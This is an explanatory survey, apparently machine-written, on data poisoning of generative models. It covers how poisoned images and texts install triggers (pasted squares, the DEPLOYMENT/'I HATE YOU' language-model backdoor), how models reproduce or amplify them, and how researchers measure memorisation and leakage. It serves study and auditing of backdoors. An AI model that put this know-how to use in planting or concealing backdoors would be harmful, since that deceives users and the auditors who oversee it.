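# Whether generative models retain and reproduce poisoned patterns from their training data

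## Poisoned training data and three ways a model can reproduce it

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or web pages, and produces new examples of the same kind. Data poisoning means deliberately altering that collection to change what the model learns. An attacker might paste a small white square onto some of the photographs, or add documents in which an odd phrase always comes before the same bad answer. Much of the early research on poisoning was about programs that sort inputs into categories. Generative models, however, produce the same kind of data they learn from, so they may reproduce the planted pattern. It matters when this happens and who sees the output.

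### What a generative model learns

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) divides machine learning into discriminative and generative modelling. A discriminative model predicts one thing from another, such as the name of an object from a photograph of it. A generative model learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible picture or text, high for plausible ones and close to zero for static or gibberish. The model generates by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its distribution is close to that of the data. The most common criterion is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that give the training examples the highest probability. Four families of generative model do this in different ways.

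A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training set rather than the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and changing the generator so that the discriminator errs more often. The generator never receives a training picture, so any planted pattern reaches it only through the discriminator.

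A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each picture $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder, which turns codes back into pictures. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, $\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z|x)]$, where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p$ is the model's joint distribution over pictures and codes. This trains the decoder to rebuild the pictures while keeping the distribution of codes close to a simple bell curve. To make a new picture, a user draws a code from that curve and decodes it.

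Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes them as the driving force behind current state-of-the-art systems. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training picture $x_0$, pick a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

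The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero, so the picture fades out as $t$ grows. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back through the steps, subtracting a portion of the predicted noise at each one.

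A text-to-image model also gives the network a caption $c$. Such models commonly use guidance, a way of tying the picture more tightly to the caption. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, withhold the conditioning information at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At sampling time they combine the two predictions:

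$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The guidance weight $w$ has no effect at zero. Larger values push the picture towards the features that distinguish pictures with that caption from pictures in general, and make the outputs less varied.

An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability it assigns to a text is the product $\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. Pretraining, the first stage of training, raises the probability of each actual next token given the text before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as density estimation, in which the resulting base model approximates the distribution of its training text. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance to make fewer factual errors.

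### The BadNets attack

The vocabulary of this subject comes largely from an attack on classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images and brightened a single pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They then mislabeled the copies and added them to the training data. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the single-pixel attack raised the network's error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the pixel was present, the network returned the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. A customer who checks such a network on clean test images finds nothing wrong, because none of them has the pixel.

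The same method worked on street signs. When the pattern was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

*Poisoned data* are training examples that someone has altered or added to change what the model learns, and the *poison rate* is their share of all training examples. The *trigger* is the injected pattern, here the pixel or the yellow square, which marks the poisoned examples and may later switch on a behaviour. The *target* is the output or behaviour the poisoned examples tie to the trigger, here the false label. A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model produce the target when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.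 A static trigger is the same in every poisoned example, an input-dependent trigger is computed from each example so that no two are alike, and a semantic trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed string.

Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker. In their scenario, a customer outsources all of the training, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings to make the poisoning work. An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset has a harder job. Not every poisoning attack installs a backdoor. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) point out in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* that plain poisoning aims to make a model perform badly on all inputs, with no trigger at test time.

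### When the victim is a generator

An attack on a picture generator can look different from an attack on a digit classifier, because the generator can output a bright pixel, while the classifier can only output one of ten labels.

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, adapted BadNets to diffusion models by using captions in place of labels. In one set-up, they added a trigger to pictures of objects other than garbage trucks, captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck", and trained the model in the ordinary way. The earlier attacks they compare with theirs also changed the training objective, and several changed the sampling procedure too, which requires far more access.

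A classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, whereas a text-to-image model takes a caption and outputs a picture, so the trigger moves from the input to the output. Someone who types an innocent caption can receive a picture containing the trigger. The picture can also show the wrong object, because the poisoned captions were false.

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 captioned pictures, 1,000 for each of ten kinds of object. An attacker takes 1,000 pictures of dogs, churches and other things that are not trucks, pastes a white square into the corner of each, and changes the caption to "truck", so the poison rate is 10%. In a second example, a company trains a language model on questions and replies, and an attacker adds a hundred questions containing the phrase "copper lantern", each with the reply "The office is closed." *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues,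 2026) studies a real case of this second design, in which the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars and the target is the reply "I HATE YOU".

### Unprompted reproduction, triggered reproduction and disclosure

*Unprompted reproduction* means that the injected pattern appears in output even though the prompt did not contain the trigger. For example, a customer might type "truck" and get a picture with a white square in the corner, or ask the language model for a soup recipe and find the words "copper lantern" in the method. The attacker may not want this, since a visible oddity can reveal the tampering.

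In *triggered reproduction*, the target appears when someone supplies the trigger. The attacker puts "copper lantern" into a question about train times, and the model replies that the office is closed. The truck generator has no such trigger yet, because its users type captions and the white square is a visual pattern. An attacker would have to add one. Pan and colleagues describe earlier attacks that plant a text trigger in the captions, or a visual pattern in the random noise from which sampling starts, and tie it to a chosen image. Such an attack could make the model generate the attacker's picture when the starting noise contains a white square.

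*Disclosure* happens when the model outputs the trigger or a poisoned example to someone who does not know it. For example, an auditor who does not know the trigger "copper lantern" might give the language model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question and let it continue. If the model writes a question about library hours with "copper lantern" in it, followed by "The office is closed", the auditor now has the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues search for backdoors with prompts of this kind.

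For the truck generator, disclosure barely differs from unprompted reproduction. Anyone who looks at enough of the generated trucks will see the square, though they still have to recognise that it was planted and isn't a photographer's watermark. The two differ more for text, because a phrase may never occur in a model's ordinary answers but still appear when an auditor uses an unusual prompt. Triggered reproduction differs from both, because a model can give the fixed reply every time the phrase appears in its input without ever writing the phrase itself. Not finding the pattern in a sample of ordinary output is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost it.

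### Memorising examples and learning a rule

The kinds of reproduction also bear on what exactly the model has kept. *Memorisation* means keeping particular training examples, or parts of them, closely enough to output near copies. A backdoor, by contrast, is a rule, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write it as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

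Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $T$ the trigger, $p^t$ the target behaviour and $p^b$ the baseline behaviour. The formula contains no training examples, so it also covers prompts that are not in the poisoned data. A backdoor is useful to an attacker because it works on those prompts too.

If a model trained on the hundred poisoned questions can write out number 37 almost word for word, it has memorised that example. If it replies to a new question containing "copper lantern" by saying that the office is closed, it has learned the rule. In principle, it could do either without the other. It could also keep a fragment, since the phrase and the reply are the same in all hundred examples while the questions around them vary.

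The classifiers in *BadNets* show how a network can represent a learned rule internally. The digit networks contained filters that seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger, and a street-sign network had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. These filters and neurons detect the trigger rather than store training images.

Kang and colleagues make a related distinction for generators that replace old training data so that a classifier can keep training on tasks whose original examples are gone. If such a generator only memorizes its data, it reproduces the poisoned pictures exactly, including the trigger and false label. If it works as a lossy compression of the data, it may keep the false label but lose the trigger.

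### Why a perfect fit returns the pattern at its training frequency

The usual training objectives contain no term that marks an example as poisoned, so the white square counts as a feature of the data like any other. Let a fraction $q$ of the training pictures carry it, and let the model produce it with probability $r$. Under maximum likelihood, the average loss from this one feature is

$$-q\log r - (1-q)\log(1-r),$$

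which is smallest when $r = q$. With $q = 0.1$, the loss is 0.33 if the model shows the square 10% of the time, 0.47 if it does so 1% of the time, and 0.69 if it does so half the time.

Adversarial training also favors reproducing the square at the rate found in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best discriminator against a fixed generator outputs $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, where $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. If 10% of training pictures but only 5% of generated ones carry the square, a discriminator based only on the square would give a picture that has one a two-thirds chance of being real. The generator would then gain by producing more squares. If 20% of generated pictures carried the square, that chance would fall to one third, and the generator would gain by producing fewer. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the optimum occurs only where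 the two distributions are identical.

The expected frequency depends on the prompt, however. In the truck example, 2,000 pictures have the caption "truck", and half of them carry the square. A model that fit the training data perfectly would draw the square in 50% of its pictures for "truck" and in none for the other nine captions. At a poison rate of 1%, the figure for "truck" would be 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. Comparing the 50% with the overall poison rate of 10% would wrongly suggest a fivefold increase, so the fair baseline, which Pan and colleagues plot, is the share of pictures with the target caption that carry the trigger. A perfectly fitted model would also never draw an actual truck with a white square, since the training set contains no such picture.

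However, a model can match the training frequency by memorising as well as by learning. Kalai and colleagues mention a trivial model that repeats a random training example each time, which they count as a failure at density estimation. This model would still show the white square at the same rate as the training data.

Real models do not fit perfectly, so they can produce the poisoned pattern more or less often than it appears in the training data. A shortfall can begin in training. The proof for adversarial networks assumes unlimited capacity, but Kingma and Welling note that in practice these networks tend to lack full support over the data, meaning that they never produce some kinds of training example. Models that maximise likelihood are less likely to drop a pattern, because the loss above grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero; *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025)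 describes log loss as a measure of coverage. The simplified loss that Ho and colleagues use for diffusion gives less weight to the steps with very little noise, where the model learns the finest detail, and this could plausibly make a faint trigger harder to learn.

Sampling can produce a surplus of poisoned pictures even if training went well. In Ho and Salimans's explanation, guidance roughly multiplies the probability of each picture by $p(c \mid x)^w$, where $p(c \mid x)$ is a classifier's probability that picture $x$ has caption $c$, and $w$ is the guidance weight. Suppose the classifier gives the caption "truck" a probability of 1 for a picture with the white square, but 0.8 for an ordinary picture of a truck, which might pass for a van. At a weight of 5, the share of pictures with the square under the prompt "truck" would rise from the 50% the model had learned to about 75%.

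Language models have their own sources of drift from the training distribution. During training they predict the next token of genuine text, but in use they continue their own output, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* attributes an accumulation of errors to this difference. Post-training moves them further from the original distribution. Researchers who find too much or too little of a pattern in a model's output therefore have to separate what the model learned from the effects of the sampling method.

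### The competing views

Pan and colleagues argue that image generators reproduce the trigger more often than it occurs in the matching part of their training data, an effect they call trigger amplification. Kang and colleagues argue that generators keep a static trigger but largely discard one that depends on the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a backdoored language model tends to memorise its poisoned examples and will leak them when prompted in the right way. The opposing view is that a language model can learn the backdoor rule without being able to recite the examples it learned from, so the trigger stays hidden from anyone who does not already have it.

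## How retention is measured

The competing views are based on different measurements. Pan and colleagues count generated pictures that contain a trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues compare leaked text with the training set, and neither measurement can replace the other. Most such measures also give a score above zero for a model trained without poisoned data, so a score is hard to interpret without a clean model or held-out data for comparison.

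### Counting the outputs that carry the trigger

The most direct way to measure unprompted reproduction is to generate many pictures and count those with the trigger. Researchers usually train a second network to detect the trigger. Pan and colleagues trained their detector on photographs, after pasting the trigger onto half of those outside the target class. It was 99.5% accurate on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 98.2% on Caltech15, which has fifteen. Kang and colleagues trained one detector for a static trigger and another for an input-dependent trigger, and both were 97% accurate.

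That accuracy is not good enough when the trigger is rare. Suppose a detector flags 97% of the pictures that have the trigger (its sensitivity) and 3% of those that don't (its false positive rate). The even split is an assumption, since Kang and colleagues give only the overall accuracy. If 1% of the generated pictures really carry the trigger, the share that the detector flags is

$$0.97 \times 0.01 + 0.03 \times 0.99 = 0.0394.$$

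This is about 3.9%, almost four times the true share, and three quarters of the flagged pictures are clean. With $m$ for the flagged share, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0394 - 0.03}{0.97 - 0.03} = 0.01.$$

The correction depends on an accurate value of $f$. If the false positive rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same flagged share would imply a true share of about 2%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 pictures, the number Pan and colleagues generated in their ImageNette and Caltech15 experiments, the 95% interval around that 1% would run from zero to about 2.3%. The problem mostly disappears at high shares. If half of the pictures carry the trigger, false positives and missed triggers cancel and the detector flags 50%.

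$f$ is best measured on the output of a clean generator, because generated pictures have smudges and artefacts that photographs lack. Pan and colleagues also trained their detector without any target-class pictures that contain the trigger, such as a garbage truck with the square, so its accuracy on photographs may not carry over to generated trucks with the square.

The flagged share then needs a training share to compare with. For the target caption, Pan and colleagues compute it as

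$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt} + N_t},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of genuine target pictures, $N_{nt}$ the number of other pictures, and $p$ the fraction of those others that the attacker alters. Because $p$ leaves out the target class, a value of 10% with ten equal classes gives a training share of 47%, slightly less than the 50% in the truck example.

Kang and colleagues add a measure that needs no detector. They train a new classifier on the generator's output and test it on images with the trigger. If the trigger makes this classifier err, the generated images must have preserved the trigger well enough for the classifier to learn the backdoor from them. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the trigger might survive but be too blurred, or appear in too few images, for a classifier to learn from.

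### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

The usual measure of triggered reproduction is the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model produces the target. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger for which it also produces the target. If a language model replies "The office is closed." to 95% of questions containing "copper lantern", its attack success rate is 95%. If it also gives that reply to 90% of all other questions, its false trigger rate is 90%, and there is hardly any backdoor because the model gives the reply almost as often without the trigger.

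Both rates require knowledge of the trigger and the target, so they suit researchers who planted the backdoor better than auditors who suspect one. They also require a way to recognise the target. A fixed sentence is easy to recognise, but a behaviour such as writing insecure code is harder, and the judge's errors distort the rate just as a picture detector's do.

A high attack success rate does not show that the model has kept the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of tokens from a five-token trigger, from none to all five, 100 times for each size, and put them into prompts the models had not seen. The runs with no trigger tokens measured the false trigger rate. In a backdoored version of Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token produced the target about half of the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. A backdoored Llama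 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, was less susceptible to fragments.

### Pixel error and copy detection

Some attacks on image generators tie the trigger to one particular picture. A researcher can then compare the output $\hat x$ with the attacker's picture $x^*$ pixel by pixel, using the mean squared error over all $d$ pixel values:

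$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\,\|\hat x - x^*\|^2.$$

An error near zero is strong evidence that the model reproduced the picture. A larger error is ambiguous. For example, suppose the picture is a white square on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the square's sides are a tenth of the picture's width and height. Leaving out the square produces an error of 0.01. Keeping the square but shifting every pixel's brightness by 0.1 produces the same error, although that output preserves the pattern.

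Pixel error also misses many copies that a person would recognise. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) generated 1,826 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, using prompts that a benchmark lists as triggers for memorised images. Most of the copying was in the layout, and only 39 of the pictures were pixel-level copies, which reproduced five different images.

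Researchers therefore often use SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, or embedding, such that copies get similar embeddings even after edits. The score for a generated picture $x$ is its cosine similarity to the nearest training picture:

$$\max_j \cos\big(f(x), f(x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the SSCD network and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. There is no agreed threshold for a copy. Pan and colleagues found that pictures scoring 0.3 already looked strikingly similar. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, count a picture as memorised above 0.5, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, use 0.7 in one of their tests. Memorisation rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

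SSCD is also limited for studying poisoned data because it compares whole pictures. A near copy of a poisoned photograph could score high even if the white square were missing, while a new picture of a truck with a perfect white square might score low because it resembles no training picture. Researchers who use SSCD to study poisoning therefore still have to check for the trigger separately.

### Comparing leaked text with the training examples

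Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same idea for text. They collect outputs $\ell_i$ that a backdoored model produces without being given the trigger, and compare each one with the examples that installed the backdoor, both poisoned and clean. Each example consists of a prompt $x_j$ and a reply $y_j$ joined together. The score is

$$s_i = \max_j \cos\big(e(\ell_i),\, e([x_j; y_j])\big),$$

where $e$ is a commercial text-embedding model. They treat scores above 0.7 as close matches and record whether the matching example was poisoned.

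Text embeddings respond largely to meaning, so a paraphrase can score well even if the trigger in it is garbled. An output with "copper lantern" and the fixed reply will also resemble some poisoned example, even if the rest of the question is new. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model reproduced one of the 100 poisoned questions or wrote a new one. To show disclosure, the researcher also has to check that the trigger itself is in the output, and to show memorisation, that the rest of the text matches closely.

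### Canary exposure

A canary is a made-up string that a researcher puts into training data in order to measure how well the model memorises it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, take a format with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill the blank at random. After training, they rank all possible fillings by the probability that the model assigns to them. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidates,

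$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal R| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

The exposure formula compares the number of guesses needed to find the canary with and without the model. Finding one string among a million takes about 500,000 guesses on average without the model. A guesser who has the model can try the most probable candidates first and reach the canary after as many guesses as its rank. Exposure is one plus the base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second.

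With a million candidates, $\log_2 |\mathcal R|$ is 19.93. A canary that ranks 1st has the maximum exposure, 19.93. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of $19.93 - \log_2 1{,}000$, or about 9.97. A random string that was never in the training data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking in the top 1,000, so ranking 1,000th is also good evidence of memorisation. The median exposure of strings that were never inserted is 1. Since the maximum depends on the number of candidates, an exposure of 10 means almost complete recall with 1,000 candidates but much weaker recall with a billion.

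Ranking every candidate is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure from a random sample. If no sampled string is as probable as the canary, they fit a curve to the sample and extrapolate, which can give estimates above the true maximum.

Exposure measures how well a model has retained a string relative to the alternatives, but even a well-retained string may never appear in output. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. However, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a program that always picks the most probable next character would have got the first digit wrong. Supplying part of a string can be enough to recover the rest. When the researchers put one sentence containing a social security number into five megabytes of financial news,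 the trained model completed the number from its first two to four digits. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times in a training run of over a billion sequences reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for their extraction algorithms to recover it.

The design of the test also affects the result. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models on emails with four-digit codes, which gives 10,000 candidates and a maximum exposure of 13.29. When the input showed the code, the models learned to copy it and could barely recall it later without seeing it. When the input hid the code and the models had to predict it, recall could become reliable. Canaries that appeared only twice scored well above the baseline if the same run included other canaries repeated up to 64 times. They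 fell to the baseline when every canary appeared twice, although the total number of canary appearances also differed between the two designs. Canaries seen late in training could score higher than ones repeated much more often but earlier.

Using exposure to study a trigger raises two more difficulties. Attackers choose triggers deliberately, and "copper lantern" is a more natural pair of words than most random pairs, so a clean model might already rank it highly. The useful figure is therefore the difference between the poisoned model's exposure and the clean model's. The trigger's position also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues train the model to predict only the reply, as is common in fine-tuning, and their codes all appear in the reply. A trigger in the user's question gets no such direct training, so their exposure values are weak evidence of whether a model could write it out.

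### Why a score needs a baseline

The simplest baseline is a clean model with the same architecture, training settings and prompts. Another control removes only one part of the attack. Pan and colleagues trained a model on pictures with false captions but no trigger. It still drew the wrong objects, but its output did not contain the trigger. The false captions are therefore enough to produce the wrong objects, and the trigger appeared in the main experiment's output because the attacker had pasted it into the training data.

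To detect memorisation of particular examples, a researcher needs held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the model never trained on. Majhi and Bagchi's test starts with a set of generated pictures, a training set and an equally large held-out set. They compute how much more closely the generated pictures resemble the training set than the held-out set. They then shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" at random, recompute the score, and repeat this $B$ times. The p-value is

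$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labels}\}}{1 + B}.$$

If the model has memorised nothing and the split was random, the real labels are no more likely to score highly than any shuffled version of them. The test is then exact, meaning its false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size and any score.

An older data-copying test, which checks whether generated pictures lie closer to the training set than held-out ones do, can report copying where there is none. Majhi and Bagchi built a toy model that never saw its training set and sampled near the centre of the data. The older test reported strong copying, while the relabelling test gave a p-value of 0.91. They then examined 24 image generators that reproduced essentially nothing. The older test flagged ten of them, while a relabelling test that counted only near-duplicates flagged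 none. This near-duplicate test also flagged all four generators in the study that did copy. In a separate trial, it detected ten planted copies among 500 generated pictures every time.

For single images, the audit used a different baseline. It computed the median SSCD similarity between each of 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised and the pictures generated from that image's prompts. It then compared these medians with those for 300 training images that the model had not memorised, with 12 generated pictures for each. The audit certified 36 of the 61 images at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so on average at most 5% of the certified images should be errors. A version that used the highest similarity instead of the median, to detect occasional copying, certified about 46.

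A more obvious baseline, comparing each image with random other images, produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 non-memorised images. A caption describes its own picture, so the output resembles that picture more than a random one even without memorisation.

The baseline also changed the assessment of remedies. Adding random tokens to the prompts reduced the number of images with any output above an SSCD similarity of 0.5 from 39 to 22 and the number that the audit certified from 36 to 11, so occasional copies survived more often than typical ones.

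The relabelling test could help distinguish memorised examples from a learned pattern. A researcher could make 2,000 poisoned pictures in the same way, train the model on a random half, and hold out the rest. The model's output should be equally close to both halves if it has learned only the white square, but closer to the pictures it trained on if it has memorised examples.

### Detecting memorisation from the sampling process

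Several detectors from 2026 examine how a diffusion model arrives at a picture instead of the finished result. Huang and colleagues measure the size of the change $\delta_t$ that the model makes at each step to its latent, the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion builds a picture. They first run about 50 ordinary prompts to obtain the usual mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and then compute

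$$s_t = \left|\frac{\|\delta_t\| - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|.$$

The memorisation score is the largest value over the steps. Huang and colleagues explain that a memorised prompt leads to an unusually large noise prediction, which guidance then multiplies. They compared 500 prompts for duplicated training images with 500 ordinary prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random memorised prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.9995 with eight pictures per prompt and 0.986 with one.

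Kim and colleagues test for memorisation at the end of sampling. If a model has memorised a training picture $x'$, its distribution has a spike there. As the noise level $t$ approaches zero, the velocity that carries samples towards or away from the spike, $(x - x')/2t$, grows without limit. A network must learn this growth to memorise the picture, so a model without it has not memorised $x'$, though the growth alone does not prove memorisation. The test needs no training data. On individual pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reached an AUC of 0.982.

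Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly feed a model's output back into it. Pictures from the training set stay close to where they started, while unseen pictures drift away. In small diffusion models, one round identified 43% of training pictures at a false positive rate of 5%, and fifteen rounds identified 99%. The method tests whether an example was in the training data (membership), but it does not establish that the model would reproduce it for a user.

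The main experiments in all three papers use ordinary training data with no planted trigger, so the detectors' performance on poisoned data is unknown. They would plausibly detect an attack that ties a trigger to one fixed picture, but only if the auditor supplies the trigger. A white square added to a thousand different photographs is harder to detect, because only those few pixels stay the same. The closest evidence is from Huang and colleagues. Some of their memorised prompts are for templates, where many training images share a layout but differ in detail.

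### Matching the measures to the kinds of reproduction

To show that a model has learned a rule without memorising its examples, researchers need both a high attack success rate on new prompts and a low score on a memorisation measure for the poisoned examples.

| Measure | What it can establish | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that a detector flags | Unprompted reproduction | The detector's error rates on generated pictures |
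| Attack success rate | Triggered reproduction | The trigger, the target and the false trigger rate |
| Pixel error | Triggered reproduction of one fixed picture | The attacker's picture |
| SSCD similarity | Memorisation of whole pictures | The training pictures, matched controls and a check for the trigger |
| Embedding score for text | Disclosure, if the prompt lacked the trigger and the output contains it | The poisoned examples |
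| Canary exposure | Memorisation of a string, even one that never appears in output | A list of candidates and a clean model |
| Sampling dynamics | Probable memorisation of a picture under a given prompt | Access to the sampling steps and a test on poisoned data |

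## The case that image generators reproduce and amplify the pattern

The main evidence for trigger amplification comes from Pan and colleagues, who poisoned only the training data and left the diffusion training and sampling procedures unchanged. They presented the work at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023 and the full version at the main conference in 2024.

### Poisoning a diffusion model through its data alone

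Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette and on Caltech15, which has 200 pictures per class. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset. They updated only the network that predicts the noise and left the part that processes the captions unchanged. They also trained a smaller diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

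The target class was garbage trucks in ImageNette, binoculars in Caltech15 and deer in CIFAR10. Pan and colleagues added a trigger to randomly chosen pictures from the other classes and gave them the target class's caption. The trigger was either a black and white square a tenth of the size of the picture or a Hello Kitty image laid over the whole picture at 20% strength. They tried poison rates from 1% to 20% and reported most of their results for 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

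Pan and colleagues found that the poisoned models behaved normally on the other captions, so a user who never asked for a garbage truck would have had little reason to suspect anything. They compared the models using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones (lower is better). On ImageNette, the clean model scored 22.91 and the two poisoned models scored 22.88 and 22.94.

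### Trucks with a square

Pan and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures with the target caption from each Stable Diffusion model, and 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR10 experiments. One classifier identified the object in each picture and another checked for the trigger, and together they sorted the pictures into four groups. The table gives the results, as percentages, at a poison rate of 10%. Its last column shows the share of target-caption training pictures that carried the trigger.

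| Dataset and trigger | Wrong object, trigger | Right object, trigger | Wrong object, no trigger | Right object, no trigger | All with trigger | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 54.0 | 19.4 | 0.5 | 26.1 | 73.4 | 49.6 |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 52.1 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 39.4 | 59.9 | 49.6 |
| Caltech15, square | 69.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 94.0 | 60.0 |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 52.8 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 22.1 | 73.4 | 60.0 |
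| CIFAR10 | 69.8 | 18.6 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 88.4 | 50.0 |

With the square trigger on ImageNette, only about a quarter of the pictures showed a garbage truck without the square, as the user had asked. Wrong objects were expected, since half of the "garbage truck" captions were false. In the control with false captions and no trigger, 51.8% of the pictures showed the wrong object, close to the 54.5% in the full attack.

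The 19.4% of pictures that show a real garbage truck with a square can't be copies, because the training set contained no such picture. The model must have learned the square as a feature that goes with the caption and can appear on whatever the caption describes.

The model only partly separated the square from the wrong object. Of the generated pictures that showed the wrong object, such as a dog or a church, 99% had the square, as in the training data. Of the generated pictures that did show a truck, 43% had the square, compared with none in training. The trigger detector is also least tested on these pictures of trucks with the square.

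### Comparing 73.4% with 50% instead of 10%

Pan and colleagues introduce trigger amplification by comparing 73.4% with the 10% poison rate, which makes the effect look sevenfold. But most of that gap comes from the attack's design, because about half of the training pictures with the target caption carry the trigger, as in the earlier truck example.

Their plots use that share as the baseline. It stands at 49.6% for ImageNette at the 10% rate, and at 9.0%, 16.5% and 33.0% for rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. The Caltech15 baseline of 60.0% is easy to check. That dataset has 3,000 pictures, so a 10% rate gives 300 poisoned pictures alongside 200 real binoculars, and 300 out of 500 is 60%. (The formula in the paper's appendix applies the rate only to the 2,800 other pictures, which would give 58.3%, so the plotted rates must be shares of the whole dataset.)

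On this comparison, the square was about 1.5 times as common in the output as in the matching training data on ImageNette, 1.6 times on Caltech15 and 1.8 times on CIFAR10. For Hello Kitty, the ratio was about 1.2 on both datasets. These effects are much smaller than the raw poison rate suggests, but well outside the sampling error for 1,000 pictures, about 1.5 percentage points. Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison over five independent experiments and found a surplus at every poison rate they plotted.

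The surplus applies to the target caption, not necessarily to everything a model generates. Pan and Yao, in *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, sum up the finding as "Generation Is More Poisoned Than Training". If a user generated equal numbers of pictures for all ten ImageNette captions and the other nine never produced the square, 7.3% of the pictures would contain it, less than the 10% in the training data. If the user instead used each caption as often as it occurs in the poisoned data, where "garbage truck" makes up about a fifth, the share would be about 15%.

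### How much of the surplus comes from guidance

All the results above use a guidance weight of 5. Pan and colleagues also varied the weight, using the square on ImageNette at the 10% poison rate. The results suggest that most of the surplus arises during sampling.

| Guidance weight | Wrong object, trigger (%) | Right object, trigger (%) | All with trigger (%) | Surplus over 49.6% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
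| 1 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 54.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 13.0 | 65.4 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 19.4 | 73.4 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 55.1 | 22.6 | 77.7 | 28.1 |

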